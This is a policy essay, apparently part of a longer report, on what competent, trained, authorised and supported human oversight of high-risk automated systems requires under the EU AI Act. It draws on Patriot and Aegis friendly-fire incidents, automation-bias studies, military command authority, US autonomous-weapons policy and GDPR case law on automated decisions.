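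The Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to handle each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home very confident in the system. It then lowered the experience level of its crews and cut their training. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the hazards and urged system and training developers to be cautious about the automatic mode, without success.

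During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, described in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in the same campaign. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

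After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired, so the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher engages whatever the system has classified as a threat, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18. Hawley concluded that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

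The Tornado crew died for a different reason. The system had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Given the account of the F-18, this probably describes the Tornado. If so, the battery crew in the Tornado case approved a mistake it had a chance to question, and practice in doubting classifications might have helped. In the F-18 case, the battery fired although its tactical director did not intend it to, and he needed to know what his order would do in each mode.

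Investigators partly blamed training for the Patriot missile system's friendly fire problems. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing, which found that for 12 years the Army had trained the officers controlling Patriot fire to focus mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

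A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, emphasised the system more. According to SpaceNews's summary, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The task force also faulted the poor performance of combat identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

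The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. He found that training before 2003 concentrated on certifying crews for the duty rotation, and that crews showed they were ready by carrying out procedures correctly. He called both the resulting skills and the software brittle because they failed when a situation did not fit the pattern.

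That finding should worry anyone who relies on paragraph 2.9.b(7). The paragraph did not exist in 2003, but if it had, the Army could probably have signed such a certificate for both crews. The supermarket could likewise certify a recruiter who had learned to open an application, read its score, record a reason and click "confirm", but had never encountered a wrong score.

### What the Army changed afterwards

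The Army did respond, and Hawley thought the most important change was its acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system and show them how to confirm or reject its classification of a track. The Army also developed and validated a desktop trainer for less experienced launch crews. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* presents the trainer as a way to familiarise these crews with complex situations and improve their decisions about when to fire.

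Patriot training produced disappointing results for years. A unit that trained in 2005 and 2006 for a test of upgraded Patriot software completed its training events, but individuals and crews were not meeting their performance objectives, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. In 2013 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot training inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements.

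Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened its courses or unit training, and had mostly added new material to old curricula. Operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when crews faced situations they had not practised. The new robotics career fields that Vincent reported might let some specialists stay in one kind of work longer, but they are in the Pentagon's drone programme, not air defence.

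*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation of military accidents, in which training plays a smaller part. It traces accidents, including the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, to the way armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, long continuous operation made the system's tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* argues that better contact between the Army's users and its software contractors might have prevented the accident, but that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have.

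The acquisition account fits part of what happened in 2003. No course could have stopped the radar from producing a false track, and an interface that clearly warned the director what "ready" meant in automatic mode might have saved the F-18 regardless of his training. Hawley himself complained that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. But the account does not explain why crews trusted the system without question, as the Army had encouraged them to do. Overseers have to work with the faults that remain when the system arrives, and training is one of the few ways to prepare them.

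### The Navy's different approach

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot from ships, and can also fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compared how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis, because with such similar systems, differences in outcome might come from the organisation rather than the machine. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

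Navy training also warned sailors that the equipment could be wrong. A 1991 manual said that the device used to identify friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning, and told sailors to send as many air units as possible to check. It described training in combat systems as "a never-ending process", which implies that certifying a crew once is not enough.

Aegis has had a worse accident than Patriot. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military aircraft. They failed to take in or believe what the system showed them, rather than trusting it too much. A person trained only to be suspicious of automation might do the same.

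The comparison is suggestive but weak as evidence about training. It covers two services with different missions and only a few accidents. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it cannot show how that crew had prepared. It also contains the dangerous instruction that, if time is short and no friendly reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Sailors could learn to doubt the identification device and still shoot down an airliner by following that rule. An overseer therefore needs to practise with cases where the system is right and her own first impression is wrong, as well as the reverse.

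### Three kinds of training

Training for overseers can mean instruction in facts about AI, practice on the system itself, or practice with the system's failures. Most AI literacy courses consist of factual instruction. The experiments suggest that such instruction helps less than the EU's emphasis on literacy implies, and that a small amount may do harm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying military targets. Respondents made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off only among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore move a sceptical recruiter from distrust to over-reliance.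 The study measured existing knowledge and did not assign anyone to a course, so the knowledgeable respondents may have differed in other ways too.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets used the advice with less distortion, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is encouraging because all cadets learn about AI and about making decisions in war.

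The difference may also have other causes. West Point selects its cadets, and they expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them good reason to judge the systems carefully. Only 44.6% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and did not test them in combat. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training produced the result. Even if it did, four years at a military academy are hardly comparable to a course that a supermarket would buy for its staff.

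A trial in Pakistan tested doctors whose training was closer to such a course. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly assigned half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

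Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those who received the faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 21). Faulty recommendations therefore lowered these doctors' scores even after twenty hours of instruction. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced this effect.

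Practice on the live system alone can teach overseers to trust it too much. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the supermarket's tool gets 5% of applications wrong, a recruiter who practises on 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.95^20). If she sees none, she will have learned to use the screens and controls, but also to see checking as a waste of time.

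According to a CSET study by Kahn and colleagues, drivers who learn about assistance features only by using them can come to misuse or misunderstand them after just a few trips. Patriot crews had much more formal practice, but much of it was drills in which the right response was to follow the procedure.

The best evidence for practising with failures comes from *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008). In the experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others learned only that it could fail. The experimenters then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a recommendation, and what happened when the aid was wrong.

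Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more than those who had only been warned about them. Participants in general still checked less than they should have, and those who followed false advice tended to have checked the least. The evidence that the training increased checking is stronger than any evidence that it improved final decisions, because 24 people are too few to show reliably whether it prevented mistakes. The experiment also could not show how long the extra caution would last in a job where the aid was right for months.

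Overseers also need to know which errors their employer wants them to correct. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this indirectly with about 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany, who made decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so professional experience alone did not make them a check on discrimination. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The centre did not compare trained with untrained people, so the experiment cannot show what a course would achieve.

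The evidence favours practice with failures, though more because the alternatives fall short than because the proof is strong. Teaching facts about AI is still useful, because the recruiter cannot look for the system's weakness with foreign work histories unless somebody tells her about it. Practice on the system teaches her how to act once she has found a weakness. Neither gives her the experience of nearly accepting a convincing wrong answer, which practice with failures can provide.

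The supermarket could provide that experience by planting wrong scores among old applications. At the tool's real error rate of 5%, the recruiter would have to review about 200 applications to see ten errors. With planted errors, she could see ten in a batch of 50. But she would learn to expect one wrong score in five, four times the real rate, and might then override too many correct rankings. A sensible course would therefore end with a longer session at the real rate and count both the errors she missed and the correct scores she changed.

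The planted errors should also vary. Patriot crews practised the incidents of 2003 and still had trouble with events they had not practised. Similarly, a recruiter who has seen only cases where the tool scored career breaks too low may learn to spot only that error. Hawley warned that simulators also have difficulty with extreme situations, which are the ones that most need a skilled person. The tool's past mistakes are a good source of cases, but somebody has to keep adding new ones.

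### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better training can make human oversight work. He compared 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use such tools, and concluded that people cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them. Worse, he argues, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a person involved reassures the public and gives agencies someone to blame.

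After 35 years of experience, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising nearly autonomous systems. He considered reliable supervision of complex automation "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. American air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", but officials treated it as met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. Major General Michael Vane of the Army's air defence centre, who asked for help after the shootdowns, described the operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

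One reply is that Green's evidence mostly shows how people perform with the preparation they usually get, which is poor. Bahner and colleagues altered how carefully people checked by making a fairly simple change to their training. This is a fair objection to the claim that people cannot do the job of oversight at all, but it doesn't show that training can make them good enough at it. The Pakistani doctors' results suggest that 20 hours of the wrong kind of training will not.

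Another reply is that an overseer's performance also depends on her organisation. Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a challenging but tractable problem, provided that employers also address system design and their own policies. Hawley points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people sustain high performance in unpredictable conditions because the whole organisation stays wary of small errors. He adds that Patriot units never met that standard. This reply shifts the burden from the individual overseer to her employer, which Green would probably welcome, since he wants institutions to carry more of it.

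Armed forces can best answer Green's objection by arguing that they sometimes have no better choice. Nobody can manually fight off dozens of ballistic missiles arriving together, so Hawley accepts a high degree of automation there. He asks that crews treat the system as fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and train on difficult cases. The supermarket cannot use this defence, because it could go back to having people read the applications. The objection is therefore stronger against many civilian uses than against the military one, although the civilian rules require less training.

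Green would still allow human oversight, but before deployment an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, both subject to public review. The senior review in paragraph 4.1.d resembles the requirement for evidence. Article 26(2) contains no such step, but a deployer could reasonably read "necessary" training as training that makes the oversight work, and test whether it does before the tool goes live. If the supermarket's trained recruiters still missed most of the planted errors, the supermarket would have good reason to stop relying on them as a safeguard and to change how it uses the tool.

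## Authority: the power to decide against the system

The supermarket's recruiter only has to write down the planted errors she finds in training, but finding a real error helps the applicant only if the recruiter can change the outcome. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have authority, and under Recital 91 they should have enough to carry out their tasks properly.

The recruiter needs more than permission to decide against the tool. Suppose company policy gives her the formal power to move any applicant up the ranking. If the tool emails its rejections at midnight and she first sees them at nine, she has no practical ability to make her decision take effect. If she acts in time but the store manager moves her applicants back down whenever he disagrees, she lacks standing in the organisation. A deployer can grant formal power with one line in a policy document, so it is the most likely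 of the three to exist without the others.

### From command authority to a single shot

In the American armed forces, authority over weapons starts in federal law, which places each combatant commander under the president and the defense secretary and gives him command of his forces. He cannot transfer that command as a whole, but he can give subordinate commanders operational control, which is the authority to organise and direct forces for a mission. They can delegate parts of it further down, and he remains responsible for what they do with it.

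Rules of engagement then set the conditions for using force, both permitting and limiting it. The 2005 edition of the American standing rules lets a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic for his mission unless a specific restriction applies. A restriction might require a general's approval for a type of target, so a captain who finds one has to ask. A machine's recommendation does not change this, so a captain who may not strike a bridge on his own authority still needs approval when software ranks it first.

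Unit commanders do not need delegated authority to defend their units. Under the same standing rules, they always retain the right and the duty to do so against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, although they may limit how individual members use self-defence. A machine's mistake can widen a crew's authority through this right of self-defence, as it did when the Patriot system misclassified the British Tornado in 2003.

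Air defence crews also work under a weapons control order, which tells them what to do about aircraft they cannot identify.

| Order | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire |

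A separate arrangement determines who approves each shot. The area air defence commander normally holds engagement authority and can delegate it. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must approve each engagement. Under decentralised control, the crew fires within its orders while headquarters watches and steps in to prevent mistakes, such as an attack on a friendly aircraft.

A supermarket could give its recruitment tool similar orders. "Weapons free" would let the tool reject anyone whom the recruiter had not marked as suitable, and "weapons tight" would let it reject only people whom she had confirmed as unsuitable. She has the same formal power to override the tool under both orders, but under "weapons free" the tool can reject every application she has no time to read.

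### Ninety seconds to authorise a strike

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a night strike from the commander's point of view. At 0247 an AI model supplied by a coalition partner recommends a target, one of seven on a list, with a confidence of 0.94. The partner's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has met none of its members. He has ninety seconds to decide, and his legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice.

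The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" He then improvises a question for the partner's intelligence staff and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, and he thinks about it for the next six months.

Only the commander may authorise this strike. The model and the intelligence cell can recommend it, and the legal officer can advise against it. International law requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but this requirement does not give the advisers a veto. If the target lay outside the commander's delegated limits, he would also have to ask a superior. For strikes above a set threshold of risk, The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule, under which a second officer of a specified rank would also have to agree.

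The commander may also refuse, and The Cove ends by reminding its readers that they can say no. A subordinate who receives the commander's order has much less freedom. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, anyone who disobeys an order does so at his own risk unless the order is patently illegal, such as one to commit a crime. An operator who suspects that the software has picked the wrong building can report his doubt and ask for confirmation, but suspicion alone gives him no general right to refuse.

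The scene shows that a commander can have clear formal authority to reject a recommendation and still lack a practical way to decide whether to use it. Nobody disputed that the commander could say no, but he had only ninety seconds to find a reason in sixteen hours of other people's work, and no published Australian standard for AI recommendations to judge it by. As a single account, the scene cannot show how often commanders face such decisions.

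### Human judgment without a human in the loop

People who discuss military AI often assume that American policy requires a "human in the loop", a person who approves each use of force. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites definitions of two looser arrangements. A human "on the loop" oversees and can override a weapon that selects its own targets, while a weapon with the human "out of the loop" acts without human input.

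Directive 3000.09 requires none of these. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that its drafters left the phrase out on purpose. In his account, "appropriate levels of human judgment" means that an accountable person makes an informed decision before the use of force but may have no control over the weapon afterwards.

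His clearest example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American warships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode, and it then engages them itself. The commander has used judgment by authorising the system to protect the ship, and the operator by deciding when to switch modes, although neither approves individual shots.

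Horowitz also describes a future air-to-air missile that would use image recognition to find its target where no radio link works. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after launch. He argues that this is already true of some radar-guided missiles, and that the new one would only have a smarter seeker. A strict rule that a human must stay in the loop would therefore ban weapons that armed forces have used for decades.

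The argument is convincing as an account of the directive, but it works less well for weapons whose behavior is hard to predict, because a commander's authority in advance depends on his ability to foresee what the weapon will do. A commander who sends a missile into airspace where only enemy bombers fly has in effect decided what it will hit. He decides much less when he sends an autonomous tank into a town, because he cannot foresee whom it will meet. Horowitz accepts this difference. He expects such a tank to need far more human oversight and thinks autonomy is easier to justify in "cleaner" surroundings.

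In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), but the directive contains no such requirement. Nuclear weapons are the exception in American policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

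The directive also makes a weapon's classification depend partly on policy. The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous. Two weapons with similar capabilities could therefore face different reviews because their owners intend to use them differently. An operator's authority over each target may rest on an instruction that a later one can change.

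### The disputes of 2026

The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the internal documents. According to that report, existing procedures assume that a human operator initiates each action, but in the new version AI could start some steps in the targeting process under a person's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military personnel still make every decision to use force.

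Both accounts can be true, and the change still matters. A commander can refuse a target the software proposes, but can't easily notice one it left out or know which options its first choices ruled out. In Task & Purpose, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula distinguished AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. Software that starts those steps lies somewhere between the two, even if a person completes them. Parts of the revision are reaching public documents. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announced a targeting publication with 50 revised definitions taken from the joint publication.

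Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned about people's practical ability to exercise that control. An officer's full authority to reject a target is of little use if the next target arrives before he has checked the last one.

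Congress has focused more on formal power. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a further ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

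The committee drew heavily on the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As introduced, the bill sorts autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on the risk to life if they fail. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. The bill does not specify who must decide what at either level. NOTUS made a similar complaint about the committee's draft. The draft's list of required features, such as a means of intervention, only partly answers that complaint, because a sergeant could have such a control and still not know whether he may use it without asking.

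The Coons and Reed bill also has an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the defense committees in Congress. Any one of those committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days. This committee veto looks legally vulnerable, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

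Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), supplied other parts of the committee's draft. It defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes supervising, intervening in or terminating the use of force. But it requires mechanisms for intervention only "when appropriate given system design". That qualification is hard to avoid for a missile that flies beyond radio range, but it would also let designers limit an operator's authority by leaving out a communications link they could have included.

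The House version of the legislation would address headquarters software that Directive 3000.09 may not cover. It would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Governments have argued over similar words in Geneva, in talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed the principle that armed forces should operate these systems within "a responsible chain of human command and control", and a later draft text from the talks takes up the same idea. Under this wording, somebody in the chain must be responsible, but the person at the console need not have any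 power to refuse. States that want a stronger requirement favour "meaningful human control", which 42 of them supported in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove. The United States has consistently opposed that phrase because, as Horowitz explains, it implies closer supervision than many existing weapons receive. The negotiators' mandate required them to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block a stronger text.

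### When a human reviewer counts in data protection law

European courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a person's involvement in an automated decision is real. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, with safeguards. A company can avoid Article 22 altogether by having a person make the decision, so whether the article applies depends largely on what that person can do.

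The EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By this test, the recruiter does not count as a decision-maker if she can only confirm the tool's rejections, or if she can reverse them but sees only the score.

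The Dutch data protection authority addressed working conditions in more detail in guidance on meaningful human intervention, which it published for consultation in March 2025. It said that human intervention must not be merely symbolic, and warned that time pressure or a badly designed interface can make it so. A reviewer's authority therefore depends partly on working conditions that her job description leaves out.

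In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that it did only preparatory work and that its customers took the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. The Court of Justice gave more weight to that pattern than to the lender's formal freedom to lend anyway.

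Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and maintained that employees on its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had received standard messages without a proper hearing, and Uber had provided little information about what its reviewers knew or how they reached their conclusions. In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court considered decisions that the software made in the course of ordinary work, including its use of scores for the likelihood of fraud, and required Ola to explain more about how these worked.

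The Austrian job centre case shows that a court's ruling can depend on whether it considers overseers' formal or practical authority. Austria's public employment service, AMS, developed an algorithm that sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work, which would influence the help they received. Counsellors could change the classification. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, partly because it feared that counsellors would routinely adopt the results. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, stressing that the counsellors had the final say. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that the lower court also had to establish how decisively the algorithm's result shaped what the counsellors did.

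These rulings address whether a machine effectively took the decision, which is a narrower question than the one Article 26(2) raises, and none of them interprets that article. A recruiter might have enough influence to take a decision out of Article 22 and still lack the authority to oversee a high-risk system well. But if a court would call her involvement symbolic, the supermarket could hardly argue that she had the necessary authority.

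### The caseworker and the manager

Suppose a city uses a high-risk system to decide which benefit claims to refuse. A caseworker reads the claims and can accept a refusal on her own, but she needs her manager's approval to override it. If the refusal goes out while the manager is on holiday, the system's decision takes effect even if the caseworker disagrees with it.

Military rules usually reverse the burden, since a crew needs permission to fire but rarely needs permission to wait. The comparison has limits, because a crew that waits too long may lose its ship, and a crew ordered to engage is not free to wait. But a city risks far less by delaying a refusal for two days than a crew does by waiting under attack.

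The approval rule might still improve decisions. Suppose the caseworker, like the recruiter, corrects 30 of the system's 50 errors per 1,000 decisions but adds 38 of her own, for a total of 58. If her manager approves 90% of her justified overrides and only 30% of the mistaken ones, the total falls to about 34. If he dislikes all overrides and approves 40% of each kind, the total is about 53, more than the 50 errors the system makes alone.

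So the caseworker can be part of adequate oversight, provided the manager reads the files and can tell a good override from a bad one. The two then hold the authority together, and the city should assess both under Article 26(2). It should also let the caseworker hold back a refusal without approval until the manager answers, because otherwise she can only make suggestions.

Under the 2018 guidelines, a manager who may override any decision but never sees a case does not count as the human decision-maker on an individual claim, because he considers none of the relevant data. Signing a list of 400 refusals at once would not change that.

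He may still be useful. If he receives monthly figures on errors and complaints, he can change how the city uses the system or end its use. In this respect, he resembles Horowitz's commander, who authorises a mission and leaves the weapon to select individual targets. American policy may allow that arrangement for a missile. But Article 14 of the AI Act calls for effective oversight during use, so the city would need good reasons to rely on him alone, and it would find few when a single mistake can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

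### Does command authority have a civilian counterpart?

Statute establishes a commander's authority, everyone in uniform recognises it by rank, and a court-martial can punish a subordinate who defies it. The recruiter has only the authority that the supermarket delegates to her, which the company can withdraw by email. People outside her team may not know she has it, and a store manager who reverses her decision breaks no rule unless the company has made one.

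Some civilians hold authority that their employers cannot freely restrict. Under international maritime law, a ship's owner may not prevent the master from making a decision he considers necessary for safety at sea. The pilot in command of an aircraft has the final say over it while in charge. The GDPR forbids employers to instruct their data protection officers on how to carry out their tasks. The AI Act does not give overseers a similar status. It requires the deployer to give them authority, so a regulator might one day act against a supermarket that withheld it, but the recruiter cannot use the Act to overrule her manager.

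Her nearest military equivalent, though, is the operator rather than the commander, and the operator is no better off. Operators also hold only delegated authority, and they work under far stricter discipline, which can produce obedience to a wrong order as easily as to a right one. In 2003, a Patriot crew followed an instruction to bring its launcher to ready, and an American pilot was killed as a result.

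The operator has two advantages over the recruiter. His orders state what he may do without asking, and his commander's authority over him has a narrow limit, since no order can oblige him to commit an obvious crime. Employment and discrimination law may give the recruiter some similar protection, but it is unclear whether this covers an employee whose manager thinks she overrides the ranking too often.

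The supermarket could copy the first advantage with one page of rules. The recruiter could reinstate any applicant without asking permission. If she saw a suspicious pattern, she could hold back all rejections for two days, but she would have to ask the head of recruitment to hold them longer. A store manager who wanted to reverse her decision would have to give the head of recruitment a written reason, and no rejection would go out until someone had answered. These rules would establish her formal power and much of her practical ability. Her standing would still depend on how the head of recruitment responded the first time a store manager complained.

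## Support: time, information and staff

Written rules can authorise the supermarket's recruiter to reinstate any applicant, but she can't use that authority on applications she has no time to open. Even a competent overseer with authority needs support from her employer, which means enough time for each decision, reliable information, enough colleagues, expert advice on hard cases, and rest. The AI Act explains support even less than it explains competence, training and authority. Recital 91 at least mentions those three, but it leaves support out.

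The word "support" entered the text late in the legislative process. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duty to assign competent overseers. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, added one in 2022 that listed competence, training and authority. In June 2023 the European Parliament also wanted overseers to have "the necessary resources" to supervise the system effectively, according to eucrim's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*. The final text keeps the Council's three terms and adds "the necessary support". This looks like a compromise that kept Parliament's idea in weaker wording, but that is an inference, since the negotiators met in private. The change gives deployers some latitude, because "resources" suggests money and staff, while a company could describe a telephone helpline as "support".

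### Six hundred applications a day

Suppose the tool makes 600 recommendations a day, and a recruiter needs four minutes to read an application, compare it with the score and decide. Reviewing them all takes 40 hours a day. If breaks, meetings and training leave each recruiter 6.5 hours of an eight-hour day for review, the supermarket needs 6.2 recruiters, or seven in practice. If staff are away on 15% of working days, it needs eight on the payroll.

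| Reviewers on duty | Hours available | Minutes per application if they review all 600 | Applications they can review at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 97 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.3 | 195 |
| 4 | 26 | 2.6 | 390 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 4.55 | all 600 |

Even seven people would have little spare time, and 700 applications in a day would be too many for them. With two people, the supermarket can either have them spend only 1.3 minutes on each application or have them read about a third of the applications properly.

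If the tool gets 5% of its recommendations wrong, it makes 30 errors a day. Seven recruiters who each catch 60% of the errors they see would correct 18. Two recruiters reading 195 applications at random would see about ten errors and correct six. If the supermarket could choose 195 applications that contained 80% of the errors, the two would correct about 14, with less than a third of the staff. To do this, it would need a way to predict where the errors are. If it used the tool's own confidence scores, the recruiters would review the doubtful cases but not the mistakes that the tool scored with high confidence.

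The supermarket must also decide what happens to the 405 applications nobody reads. It could hire more recruiters, use the tool for fewer vacancies, or hold any rejections among these applications until somebody has read them.

### When too little time breaks the rule

In the European Commission's text of Article 26(3), deployers are free to organise their own resources to implement "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A supermarket with two recruiters would cite that freedom to defend short reviews. But if the provider's instructions call for a four-minute review and the supermarket allows 1.3 minutes, it is not implementing the measure.

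Most instructions will probably not give a number of minutes. The supermarket would then have to find out what its recruiters can do at the pace it sets, which it can do easily by planting errors. Suppose a recruiter wrongly overrides 1% of correct recommendations. By the arithmetic used earlier for competence, she must catch more than 19% of the tool's errors to do more good than harm. If she catches 60% at four minutes but only 15% at 1.3 minutes, staffing that leaves her only 1.3 minutes makes decisions worse than they would be without her oversight. Such staffing is hard to reconcile with any reading of "necessary support".

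A fall from 60% to 40% would be a harder case. The review would still help, and the deployer could argue that the law requires only necessary support, not the best available. No court has decided this, because the duty does not yet apply. A regulator would find it easier to act against a deployer that had based the number of reviewers on its budget and never measured what they missed.

### Crews, analysts and lawyers

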